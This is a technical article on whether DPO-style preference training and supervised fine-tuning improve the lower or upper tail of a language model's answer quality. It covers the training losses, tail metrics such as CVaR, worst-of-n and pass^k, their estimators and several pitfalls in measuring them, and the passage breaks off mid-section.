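# Do preference optimization and imitation change different tails of a language model's output quality?

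## Imitation, preference optimization and the spread of a model's answers

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. To answer a prompt, the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. Because the draws are random, the same prompt leads to different answers on different runs, some better than others. The quality scores of many answers to one prompt make up the model's quality distribution for that prompt. The upper tail is the small fraction of answers with the highest scores, and the lower tail is the small fraction with the lowest.

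Developers shape the distribution of a model's answer quality after its initial training, mostly by having the model imitate good answers and by training it on judgments about which answer is better. One view holds that preference training mainly makes the worst answers rarer, while imitation mainly makes the best answers better or more common.

A model's best and worst answers to the same prompt can differ widely in quality. For *Llama 2* (2023), its report on a family of chat models, Meta sampled up to 100 answers per prompt and scored each with a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people prefer. As the number of samples grew, the highest score kept rising while the median stayed the same. The gap also depends on temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities used to pick each token. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token,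 and the spread nearly disappears. Training changes the effect of temperature. After preference training, Meta's model reached its highest top scores at temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3, and the best temperature changed from one round of training to the next. A comparison of two models' tails therefore means little unless it includes the temperature.

### The two losses

A model fresh from pretraining continues text; it does not answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or imitation, is the step that, in the account of the training guide *What Broke & Why* (2026), turns such a predictor into a model that answers. Its data are prompts $x$, each with an example answer $y^*$. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the whole answer $y$, which is the product of its token probabilities. The loss is

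$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)\right] = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)}\left[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data, $y^*_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y^*_{<t}$ is everything before it. Lowering the loss means raising the probability of the examples. No bad answer appears anywhere in the formula. As the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka notes, an example can demonstrate tone, format and facts, but it does not identify what sets it apart from another acceptable answer.

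Preference data provide that missing comparison. Each record holds a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. The label is only relative, so both answers may be good, or both poor. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method, fits a reward model to these records and then adjusts the language model toward answers with high scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) replaced both steps with one loss on the pairs.

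Their derivation supposes that every answer has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. It then looks for the model with the highest average reward after a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The penalty is a number $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. This problem has an exact solution:

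$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \bigl(Z(x)\,\pi^*(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\bigr)$. When one subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, $Z(x)$ cancels, and only probabilities that a computer can calculate remain. Now put the trainable model $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, and write $h_\theta(y) = \log \bigl(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\bigr)$ for the change in an answer's log-probability since the reference model. The loss is

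$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Bigl[\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(y_w) - h_\theta(y_l)\,]\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Training normally starts with $\pi_\theta$ as a copy of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so $h_\theta$ is 0 for both answers and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 2 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 8. The expression inside $\sigma$ becomes $0.1 \times (2 + 8) = 1$, and the loss falls to 0.31. The loss would also fall to 0.31 if the log-probability of the chosen answer fell by 5 and that of the rejected answer fell by 15, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two changes.

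The reference model is usually a frozen copy of the model that came out of SFT. How close the new model stays to it depends on $\beta$. Lambert explains in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF that the model barely moves when $\beta$ is large, and can drift far and over-optimize when $\beta$ is small. In the exact solution, if one answer's reward is higher than another's by $\beta$, the ratio of its probability to the other's is $e$ (about 2.7) times what it was under the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues tried values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 5 in one set of experiments.

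If the rewards of the reference model's answers to a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, then the rewards under $\pi^*$ follow the same distribution shifted up by $s^2/\beta$. Both tails improve by the same amount, so the DPO objective, solved perfectly, doesn't favor the lower tail. Any asymmetry has to come from the shape of the starting distribution, the choice of pairs, or training that stops short of the optimum. The last two are usual in practice. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that the various preference methods share an optimum only in theory, since reaching it would take full data coverage and unlimited computation.

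### Order of training, and whose answers

SFT normally comes before DPO. The mathematics does not require this order, as Raschka says, but it has practical advantages. If a model already follows instructions, the comparisons can teach it finer distinctions, and its own answers are plausible enough to make informative pairs. The SFT model also serves as a sensible reference model for DPO. When Rafailov and colleagues had no SFT model, they made a reference model by running SFT on the chosen answers.

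Preference pairs are on-policy when the model in training produced the answers, and off-policy when the answers come from elsewhere. In the original DPO recipe, the answers are sampled from the reference model, so they start out as the model's own and become less typical of it as its weights change. For its reasoning models, the open model family *Olmo 3* (2025) used fully off-policy pairs, in which a strong model, Qwen3 32B, wrote every chosen answer and a much weaker one, Qwen3 0.6B, wrote every rejected answer. This choice could matter a great deal for the lower tail, because making a weak model's blunders less likely helps directly only if the model in training would have made similar ones. The training recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026) avoids DPO for a related reason and instead uses a method in which the reward acts on the model's own current answers.

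Much of the evidence on tails comes from a related method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a problem several times, and a program checks each attempt, for instance by comparing the final number with the known answer. Training then raises the probability of attempts that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of those below it. In Olmo 3's version for mathematics, a correct attempt scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success gets a weight of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Like DPO, RLVR explicitly pushes some answers down, which plain imitation does not do. Tajwar and colleagues call this a negative gradient. But RLVR samples new answers throughout training and grades them as right or wrong, while DPO uses a fixed set of answer pairs and needs to know only which answer in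 each pair is better. Findings about RLVR therefore apply to DPO only by analogy and may not hold for it.

### The tail claim and its readings

According to the tail claim, contrastive preference losses, which reward a gap between the probabilities of a better and a worse answer, mainly improve the lower tail, and imitation mainly improves the upper tail. The lower-tail half of the claim dates back at least to *Llama 2*, which argues that human writers vary, so a model that imitates them learns their poor work along with their good work, while preference training gives the poor work low scores until "the worst answers are progressively removed". Meta was using RLHF, not DPO. In the same passage, *Llama 2* also says that the skill of the best writers limits imitation and that preference training can take a model past that limit, which conflicts with the upper-tail half of the claim.

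*RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues, 2025) compared RLVR with imitation by drawing 256 answers to each competition mathematics problem and grouping similar solutions. RLVR reduced the number of distinct wrong solutions, and SFT on a stronger model's reasoning increased the number of distinct correct ones. These counts don't measure how often a user would see a wrong solution.

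"Improves the lower tail" can mean that bad answers become rarer or that they become less bad. Suppose one answer in a hundred from a medical assistant gives ten times the safe dose of a drug. Training might reduce that to one in a thousand, or it might leave one in a hundred wrong but off by only 10%. Either change raises the average of the worst 1%, but the difference between them would matter to a patient.

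In the upper tail, good answers may become more common, or the model may begin to give better answers than it ever gave before. A model that samples from its full probabilities gives every possible text some chance, however tiny, so "better than before" here means better than anything the old model would produce in a feasible number of samples. Imitating a stronger model can produce such answers. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared a 7-billion-parameter base model with a version trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. At every number of attempts tested, the version trained on R1's reasoning was more likely than the base model to solve a problem at least once.

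Such gains could come from the loss or from the data. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) attributes them to new knowledge in the teacher's answers, and argues that the usual comparison is not like for like because reinforcement learning uses only the model's own resources. A fair test of the tail claim has to train with both losses on the same good answers.

The Olmo 3 team compared further SFT with DPO on the same chosen answers, which DPO paired with a weak model's answers. SFT lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO raised it to 72.9. DPO also raised the chance of solving olympiad-qualifier problems at least once in several attempts, so a contrastive loss improved the upper tail. The team thinks SFT lowered the score because the chosen answers were weaker than what the model had already learned from. If that is right, the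 claim that imitation improves the upper tail can hold only when the model can still learn from the answers it imitates.

### Tails over samples and tails over prompts

Everything above concerns many answers to one prompt. Prompts differ too, and a model may have a few on which it does very badly. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, keep the two apart by giving each prompt $x$ its own probability $p(x)$ that a sampled answer shows some bad behavior. Many prompts turn out to have a $p(x)$ below 1% but above zero, including attacks that the model nearly always refuses. Across prompts, $p(x)$ has a distribution of its own, and much of the risk often sits with the few highest values. If $n$ prompts each get one answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is

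$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1 - p(x_i)\bigr)$$

One model might fail on every prompt with probability 0.001, while another always fails on one prompt in a thousand and never on the rest. Over a thousand randomly drawn prompts with one answer each, both have a 63% chance of at least one failure. If the first model fails, sampling another answer to the same prompt almost always fixes the problem. The second model will fail on that prompt every time, so an attacker who finds it can exploit it repeatedly.

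Published "tail" results do not always refer to the same tail. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) reports average reward on the worst prompts in a test set of 5,000, which is a tail over prompts. Prompt wording also shifts the tails over samples. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) found that better-written instructions raise both the highest and the lowest reward among the sampled answers. Scores pooled from many prompts can therefore vary widely even when the answers to each prompt hardly vary.

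### Why the average is not enough

Suppose one model writes drafts that all score 6 out of 10. Another scores 9 a tenth of the time, 3 a tenth of the time and 6 otherwise, so its average is also 6. A user who asks for ten drafts and keeps the best always gets a 6 from the first model but has a $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%, chance of getting a 9 from the second, and loses only the time it takes to discard the bad drafts. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) derives the weight that training for this kind of user should give each answer, $N q^{N-1}$, where $N$ is the number of drafts and $q$ is the share of the model's answers that score lower. With ten drafts, an answer at the 99th percentile gets a weight of about 9 and a median answer about 0.02.

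Someone who runs a model unattended cares more about how reliably it solves a problem than whether it can solve it at least once. In *Sequent-Prover* (2026), a project on formal reasoning, the SFT and DPO versions of a 4-billion-parameter model solved the same 7,213 problems at least once. The DPO version solved another 25 and the SFT version another 8, so a user who could retry and check would hardly notice a difference. DPO's steadier gains were in reliability, including how often all four attempts at a problem succeeded.

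A model's average score barely reflects changes in how often it gives disastrous answers. If a disastrous answer scores 0 on the ten-point scale and training cuts the frequency of such answers from one in a million to one in a hundred million, the average score rises by at most 0.00001. Over a million uses, though, the chance of at least one disaster falls from 63% to 1%. Ordinary testing would probably miss the change too. According to Jones and colleagues, typical evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed models handle billions each day.

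## How to measure the best and worst answers

To test whether preference optimization and imitation change different tails, we need statistics that depend mainly on the ends of the quality distribution. Several exist, but they can give conflicting results for the same model, so the choice of statistic affects which training method seems to improve which tail.

### Quantiles, CVaR and the extremes of a sample

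If $F(z)$ is the share of answers that score $z$ or less, the quantile at level $u$ is

$$Q(u) = \min\{z : F(z) \ge u\}$$

The 5% quantile, for instance, is the score at the upper edge of the worst 5% of answers. It doesn't depend on how bad the answers below that edge are. If the worst 4% went from poor to dangerous, the 5% quantile would stay where it was. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, would fall, because it is the average score of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of answers:

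$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha Q(u)\,du$$

Some authors score harm instead of quality, so the worst answers get the highest scores. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) does this and treats the mean, the quantile and CVaR as averages of quantiles that differ only in their weights. For AI agent benchmarks, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports the overall mean, the average of the worst 20% of runs, the single worst run and the share of runs that clear a threshold.

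Best-of-n and worst-of-n are the highest and lowest scores among $n$ sampled answers to one prompt. Best-of-n also refers to a way of using a model, where software generates $n$ answers and returns the one the judge scores highest. Parmas, Kim and colleagues (2026) relate these extremes to quantiles in *OrderGrad*, a method for training on ranked rewards. If every answer the model might produce is ranked between 0 (worst) and 1 (best), a random answer's rank is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, and the $j$th lowest of $n$ ranks is $j/(n+1)$ on average.

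The worst of $n$ answers therefore falls on average at the $1/(n+1)$ quantile. For $n = 8$ that is roughly the worst 11%, so worst-of-8 measures ordinary poor answers and not one-in-a-million events. An even chance of seeing a one-in-a-million answer takes about 693,000 samples, which is why work on very rare harms, such as *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), relies on special sampling methods. The expected worst-of-n is itself a weighted average of quantiles:

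$$\mathbb{E}[\text{worst of } n] = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n(1-u)^{n-1}\, du$$

CVaR gives equal weight to every answer in the worst fraction and none to the rest. Worst-of-n gives gradually less weight to better answers, and with $n = 8$ about a tenth of the weight falls on answers above the bottom quarter.

For answers that are either right or wrong, the same two ideas become pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct, and pass^k (or all-k-correct), the chance that all $k$ are correct. If a model answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$ and pass^k is $p^k$. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks, proposed pass^k because a service agent has to handle the same request correctly every time.

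### Estimates from m samples

Suppose an evaluator has $m$ scored answers to a prompt and wants the expected worst of $n$, where $n$ is smaller than $m$. Taking the lowest of the first $n$ would waste the other answers. A better estimate averages the lowest score over every possible group of $n$ answers. Sort the scores so that $r_{(1)} \le \dots \le r_{(m)}$. The $i$th score is the lowest in a group when the other $n-1$ members all come from the $m-i$ answers above it, so counting groups gives

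$$\widehat{\text{worst}}_n = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\binom{m-i}{n-1}}{\binom{m}{n}}\, r_{(i)}, \qquad \widehat{\text{best}}_n = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{m}{n}}\, r_{(i)}$$

where $\binom{a}{b}$ is the number of ways to choose $b$ things from $a$. Take four answers that score 2, 5, 6 and 9. They form six pairs, whose lower scores average 3.67 and whose higher scores average 7.33. Both estimators are unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions of the experiment they average to the true value. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves this for the best of $n$, and Parmas and colleagues give the formula for any rank.

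*A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) used worst-of-n on 60 clinical cases with ten answers each. For each group size from one to ten, the evaluators drew one random group of answers per case, recorded its lowest score, and averaged these scores over the cases. The formula above would have given the average over all possible groups from the same scores. A group of ten contains every answer to a case, so the result for that case is its single lowest score.

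With $c$ correct answers among $m$, the same counting gives

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

The fraction in the first formula is the share of groups with no correct answers, and the second formula gives the share with only correct answers. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first estimator and applied it to 200 samples per programming problem. Yao and colleagues added the second estimator.

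Putting the observed success rate $c/m$ straight into $1-(1-p)^k$ or $p^k$, instead of counting, makes pass@k too low and all-k-correct too high on average. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark that runs each of 507 business tasks 20 times, gives both this shortcut and the unbiased formula for all-k-correct. For example, a task with a true success rate of 50% has a 0.39% chance of eight successes in a row, but the shortcut with 20 trials gives 1.15% on average, about three times the true value.

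The usual estimate of CVaR, the average of the lowest $\alpha m$ scores, also makes the model look better than it is. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the true average of the worst 5% is 2.5. With 20 samples, the worst 5% is just the lowest score, which averages 4.8. More samples shrink this error. An unbiased estimate can still be less accurate than a biased one, because it can vary more from one experiment to the next. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) compares estimators of an expected maximum on both bias and average squared error, and notes that statisticians have long accepted some bias in other problems.

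### Two changes with nearly the same average

Suppose a model gives bad answers 10% of the time, ordinary answers 80% of the time and excellent answers 10% of the time, and these answers score 0, 5 and 10. Change A shifts the rates to 1%, 88% and 11%. Change B shifts them to 8.9%, 71.1% and 20%.

| | Before | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 5.00 | 5.50 | 5.56 |
| Chance of a bad answer among eight | 57% | 8% | 53% |
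| Chance of an excellent answer among eight | 57% | 61% | 83% |
| Expected worst of eight | 2.15 | 4.61 | 2.37 |
| Expected best of eight | 7.85 | 8.03 | 9.16 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 0 | 4.5 | 0.55 |
| 10% quantile | 0 | 5 | 5 |

By the mean, the two changes are almost equally good, but A mainly improves the lower tail and B the upper.

The 10% quantile is misleading here. It jumps from 0 to 5 under both changes, even though B leaves most of the bad answers in place, because B brings their share just below 10%. The definition of CVaR also matters. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the average of all scores at or below the quantile. This matches the integral when scores vary continuously, but on this three-point scale it would include every ordinary answer under B and give 4.4 instead of 0.55. Evaluators who use coarse grades should average exactly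 the worst 10% of answers and split any ties at the edge.

Both changes affect both tails because the probabilities must sum to one. In A, the share of bad answers drops to 1% and the other two kinds keep their ratio of eight to one. Each becomes 1.1 times as common, so excellent answers rise from 10% to 11% even though no training targeted them. In B, the share of excellent answers doubles and the other two kinds shrink in proportion, so bad answers become slightly less common.

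When DPO makes bad answers less likely, all other answers become more likely, so a small gain in the upper tail would not by itself count against the tail claim. The gain would have to be larger than proportional rescaling would produce. If the bad share falls from $b$ to $b'$, rescaling multiplies the chance of every other answer by $(1-b')/(1-b)$. Real training doesn't have to spread the freed probability in proportion, but the ratio gives a baseline.

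### Best and worst of 16 on real instructions

*Instruction Quality Matters* measured the best and worst answers to 1,500 instructions from UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. A language model graded each instruction on seven criteria, such as clarity and completeness, and the researchers sorted the instructions by grade into high, middle and low groups. They sampled answers from Llama-3-8B and scored them with a reward model. With 16 answers per instruction, the best score averaged 0.150 in the high group and 0.128 in the low group. The worst score averaged 0.092 in the high group and 0.063 in the low group.

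Sampling sixteen answers measures roughly the best and worst 6%. The gap between the groups is 0.030 at the bottom and 0.022 at the top, so poor instructions were associated with somewhat more damage to the worst answers than to the best. The experiment used the same model throughout, so it can't show how SFT and DPO differ.

### Judge error at the extremes

An extreme score can come from an extreme answer or from a large mistake by the judge, and taking the highest or lowest of many scores selects for both. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of public model rankings, proves that the expected maximum of several noisy scores is higher than the expected value of one, as long as the scores vary. If eight answers are equally good and the judge's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, the highest-scoring answer will appear 1.4 points better than it is,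 on average, and the lowest-scoring 1.4 points worse. If quality is also normally distributed and varies as much as the error does, half of the apparent gap between the best of $n$ answers and the average is error.

Reward models can score a correct answer below a wrong one, even on simple questions. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the request "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several correct answers because the tournament has singles and doubles events. Skywork V1, a popular reward model, gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah, a winner of the men's doubles, −19.3. It gave Jack Sock, who didn't win, −18.8. A worst-of-n test with this judge could therefore count a correct answer as the worst of the sample. ArmoRM, which *Instruction Quality Matters* used in its main experiments, gave Djokovic 0.084 and Farah's doubles partner 0.031,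 below Sock's 0.035. When the researchers behind *Instruction Quality Matters* had people check 30 pairs of answers, the majority agreed with the reward model's choice 71.4% of the time.

A judge's errors do more damage when it chooses from more answers. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) generated 4,096 answers per prompt on two mathematics benchmarks and a multiple-choice one, all with answers a program could check. They had reward models pick the best of $N$ answers, with $N$ rising from 1 to 1,024. Accuracy improved at first, but as $N$ grew further, it typically fell while the reward model's score for the chosen answer kept rising, because the selection increasingly favored answers that the reward model overrated. A rising best-of-$N$ score is therefore weak evidence of a better upper tail unless something other than the judge that selected the answers confirms the improvement.

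How soon this happens depends on how closely the scores bunch near the top. Hsu and colleagues put the scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and model the share of answers within a distance $u$ of the maximum as $u^{1/\kappa}$. Under this model, 56% of answers score above 0.9 when $\kappa = 4$, but only one in 10,000 does when $\kappa = 0.25$. They call the first case a heavy tail, though the term normally refers to extreme values that are rare but very far out. When many answers crowd near the top, picking the highest-scoring one gains little real quality, and the choice depends largely on the judge's errors. They therefore estimate $\kappa$ for each prompt and choose more cautiously when it is large, but warn that the estimate can be noisy with fewer than 50 samples.

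One remedy is to have one judge pick the extreme answers and another score them. If their errors are independent, the second judge's average doesn't include the mistakes that got the answers picked. Judges trained on similar data may share mistakes, so a program or a person is a safer second judge. A judge's overall accuracy is also a poor guide to its accuracy in the tails. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that a judge's accuracy among the best answers governs the results of training on its scores. By the same logic, a worst-of-n test needs a judge that is accurate among the worst answers.

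Using a reward model as the judge could bias a test of whether preference optimization and imitation change different tails. Viswanathan and colleagues found that reward models separate good answers from bad ones fairly well but give different scores to equally good answers. An experiment with such a judge may easily detect a drop in bad answers but miss a real improvement among good ones, which would make any training method seem to mainly improve the lower tail.

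### Temperature and length

Chen and colleagues tested a 679-million-parameter version of Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, at several temperatures. The best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, since a hundred attempts help more when they differ. An evaluator who tunes the temperature separately for each metric may report a best and a worst case that no single temperature produces. Using one temperature for every model can also mislead, because the best temperature shifts with training, as it did for *Llama 2*. Measuring both tails of each model over a range of temperatures avoids both problems but requires more sampling.

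Temperature affects answer quality partly through length. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) took database queries sampled at a temperature of 1.5 and sorted those for each prompt by length. Of the shortest fifth, 71% ran successfully, compared with 0.5% of the longest fifth, which averaged 2,742 characters. The lower tail at high temperature can consist largely of answers that are too long, so a training method that only shortened answers would appear to fix it.

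According to the review *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), people tend to prefer longer answers and reward models pick up the same preference, so many evaluations now correct for length. A simple check for the tails is to compare the models' best and worst answers within bands of similar length.

### Score ceilings

If 30% of a model's answers already get the top mark, the best of eight gets it 94% of the time. The best-of-eight score then has little room to rise, so a method that improved every answer would seem to help only the lower tail, where scores can still increase. Evaluators can guard against this by checking how many answers get the top mark before they compare upper tails.

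Bounded scales can also produce false findings about the shape of a tail. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) tested whether four open models differed in tail index, which describes how slowly extreme values become rarer. Each model completed 30,000 prompts, and Zhou scored the toxicity of the completions from 0 to 1. On the raw scale the tails looked heavy, meaning that extreme scores became rarer slowly, but much of this came from scores piling up near 1. For one model, 14% of the scores in the most toxic 1% were above 0.9. The heavy tails disappeared after Zhou replaced each score $s$ with $\log(s/(1-s))$, which stretches the scale near its ends.

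He also found that a small sample can easily create a false tail effect. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise its tail index by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. The pilot had only 100 completions in the most toxic 5%, and a standard test of how well the fitted curve matched the data did not reveal the problem.

### Pooling prompts of unequal difficulty

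Reward scores from different prompts don't share a scale. A reward model learns from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so adding ten points to every answer to one prompt would leave its predictions unchanged. If an evaluator pools scores across prompts, the "worst 5%" may be ordinary answers to prompts that score low. The score gaps in *Instruction Quality Matters* call for the same caution because they compare scores on different instructions.

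*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) avoids this by replacing each score with its rank within the prompt, which is the chance that a new answer from the same model would score lower. To compare two models, the ranks have to come from a common reference, such as the SFT model's answers, because every model ranked against its own answers would have the same even spread from 0 to 1. We can then measure the share of the DPO model's answers that fall below the SFT model's 5% quantile on the same prompt.

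Right-or-wrong scores do share a scale, but pooling them across tasks causes a different error. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, describe an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% on another. Users request the first task three times as often, so the average success rate is 35%. Calculating from that average alone gives a pass@4 of 82% and a 1.5% chance of succeeding on all four attempts. Calculating each task separately and then taking the weighted average gives the correct figures, 69% and 10%. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives the general formula for pooled pass@k as $1 - \mathbb{E}[(1-p)^k]$, where the average is over problems with different success rates $p$.

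Real benchmarks show the same pattern. In 2024 tests by Yao and colleagues, GPT-4o completed about 61% of retail tasks on a single try and about 25% on all eight tries. If every task were equally hard, the second figure would be about 2%. The model therefore succeeded reliably on some tasks and rarely or inconsistently on others.

Pass@k and all-k-correct are also sensitive to changes on different problems. Chen and colleagues show three programming problems that their 12-billion-parameter model solved with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. In 100 attempts, the model would almost certainly solve each of the first two at least once and would have a 39% chance of solving the third, so pass@100 has room to rise only on the third. The chance that eight out of eight attempts are correct is 43% on the first problem and practically zero on the other two. If imitation raised pass@100 and DPO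 raised all-8-correct, the reason might be that imitation helped on hard problems and DPO on easy ones, not that they changed opposite tails of the same distributions.

The growth of pooled pass@k with $k$ also depends on the mix of problems. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that if all problems have the same success rate, the share left unsolved shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. If success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the unsolved share is $1/(k+1)$, which shrinks far more slowly because a few very hard problems remain. Reporting each prompt's success rate, or at least separate results for easy and hard prompts, separates the effect of the problem mix from the model's performance on individual prompts.

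Evaluators must then divide their budget between more prompts and more answers per prompt. For $M$ prompts with $N$ answers each, Milletarì and Kundu show that the variance of the average success rate is

$$\frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{N}\right)$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of success rates across prompts. With 100 tasks drawn from their two-task example, the standard error is 4.8 percentage points with one attempt per task, 3.0 with eight and 2.6 with unlimited attempts. More attempts can't make up for too few prompts. A tail over samples, on the other hand, is invisible with one answer per prompt, so a test of the tail claim needs plenty of both. Giving both models the same prompts and comparing them prompt by prompt makes the budget go further, because much of the variation in difficulty then cancels out.

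## What imitation does to good and bad answers

The SFT loss is computed only on the example answers, so it can affect bad answers only indirectly. An example with a single next token shows how.

### What one example does to the probabilities

At each position, a language model computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, known as the token's logit, and converts the logits $z_k$ into probabilities:

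$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the example continues with token $y$, the loss at this position is $-\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Its derivative with respect to each logit is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - Q_k$$

where $Q_k$ is 1 for the example's token and 0 for every other token. Training moves each logit in the direction opposite to its derivative. The logit of the example's token rises in proportion to $1 - p_y$, and every other logit falls in proportion to its token's current probability.

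How much imitation lowers an alternative's probability doesn't depend on whether the alternative is correct. Suppose a medical assistant is about to state a dose and the example says "5". The model gives "5" a probability of 20%, the equally correct "five" 50%, and the dangerous "50" 30%. After one training step of size 1, the probabilities are 46%, 31% and 23%. The correct alternative has lost 19 points and the dangerous one only 7, because the correct one was more likely to begin with. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) describes this in reinforcement learning terms, where every token other than the example's gets a reward of zero and its probability falls only because the probabilities must sum to one.

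A bad token's probability can even rise for a while. If the example's token has a probability of 5%, a common alternative 90% and a rare blunder 5%, the same step raises the blunder's probability from 5% to 9%, because the common alternative's logit falls so far that both other tokens gain probability. Further steps on the same example would eventually lower the blunder's probability.

These calculations assume that each logit can change independently. In a real model, all logits come from the same weights, so training on one example also changes the answers to other prompts. *SRFT* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model before and after training. SFT changed token probabilities throughout the answers, while reinforcement learning changed them for only a small subset of tokens and left most numbers and proof statements alone.

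### Why the model covers its examples and keeps some bad answers

Averaged over the data, the SFT loss equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the distribution of examples to the model. It is lowest when the model produces every kind of example as often as it occurs in the data. Since $-\log p$ grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, the loss increases greatly if the model almost never produces some kind of example. It increases much less if the model gives some probability to answers that never occur in the data.

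Suppose 90% of the examples are formal and 10% are casual. One model writes both styles in the right proportion but produces nonsense 10% of the time. Its SFT loss is $-\log 0.9 \approx 0.11$ above the minimum. Another model never writes nonsense but uses the casual style in only one of every thousand answers. Its loss is 0.37 above the minimum, so it scores worse than the model that writes nonsense.

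If a model wrote nonsense in 1% of its answers, its loss on a whole answer would rise by only 0.01. Small errors also accumulate over a long text. If each of 500 tokens had a 0.1% chance of ruining the answer, 39% of answers would be ruined. And if 2% of the examples are bad, a model that fits the data perfectly will give bad answers 2% of the time.

A model that covers the training examples won't necessarily give varied answers. Many datasets have one answer per prompt, so a perfect fit puts all the probability on that answer and leaves none for other answers, good or bad. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) note in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* that the example's token is rarely the only valid choice. They show that many variants of SFT amount to training toward a softer target, which gives the example's token a share $\gamma$ of the probability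 and divides the rest among other tokens.

How the remaining probability is distributed affects the lower tail. Label smoothing spreads it evenly over the vocabulary. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a model that matched this target exactly would pick about one token in ten at random. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a related failure, in which adding a bonus for more evenly spread probabilities to the SFT loss made unlikely tokens more common and led to nonsense in some answers.

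### Strong pushes on unlikely examples

Imitation can also teach a model answers that it would almost never write by itself. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, make the reason visible by rewriting the SFT gradient as an average over the model's own samples:

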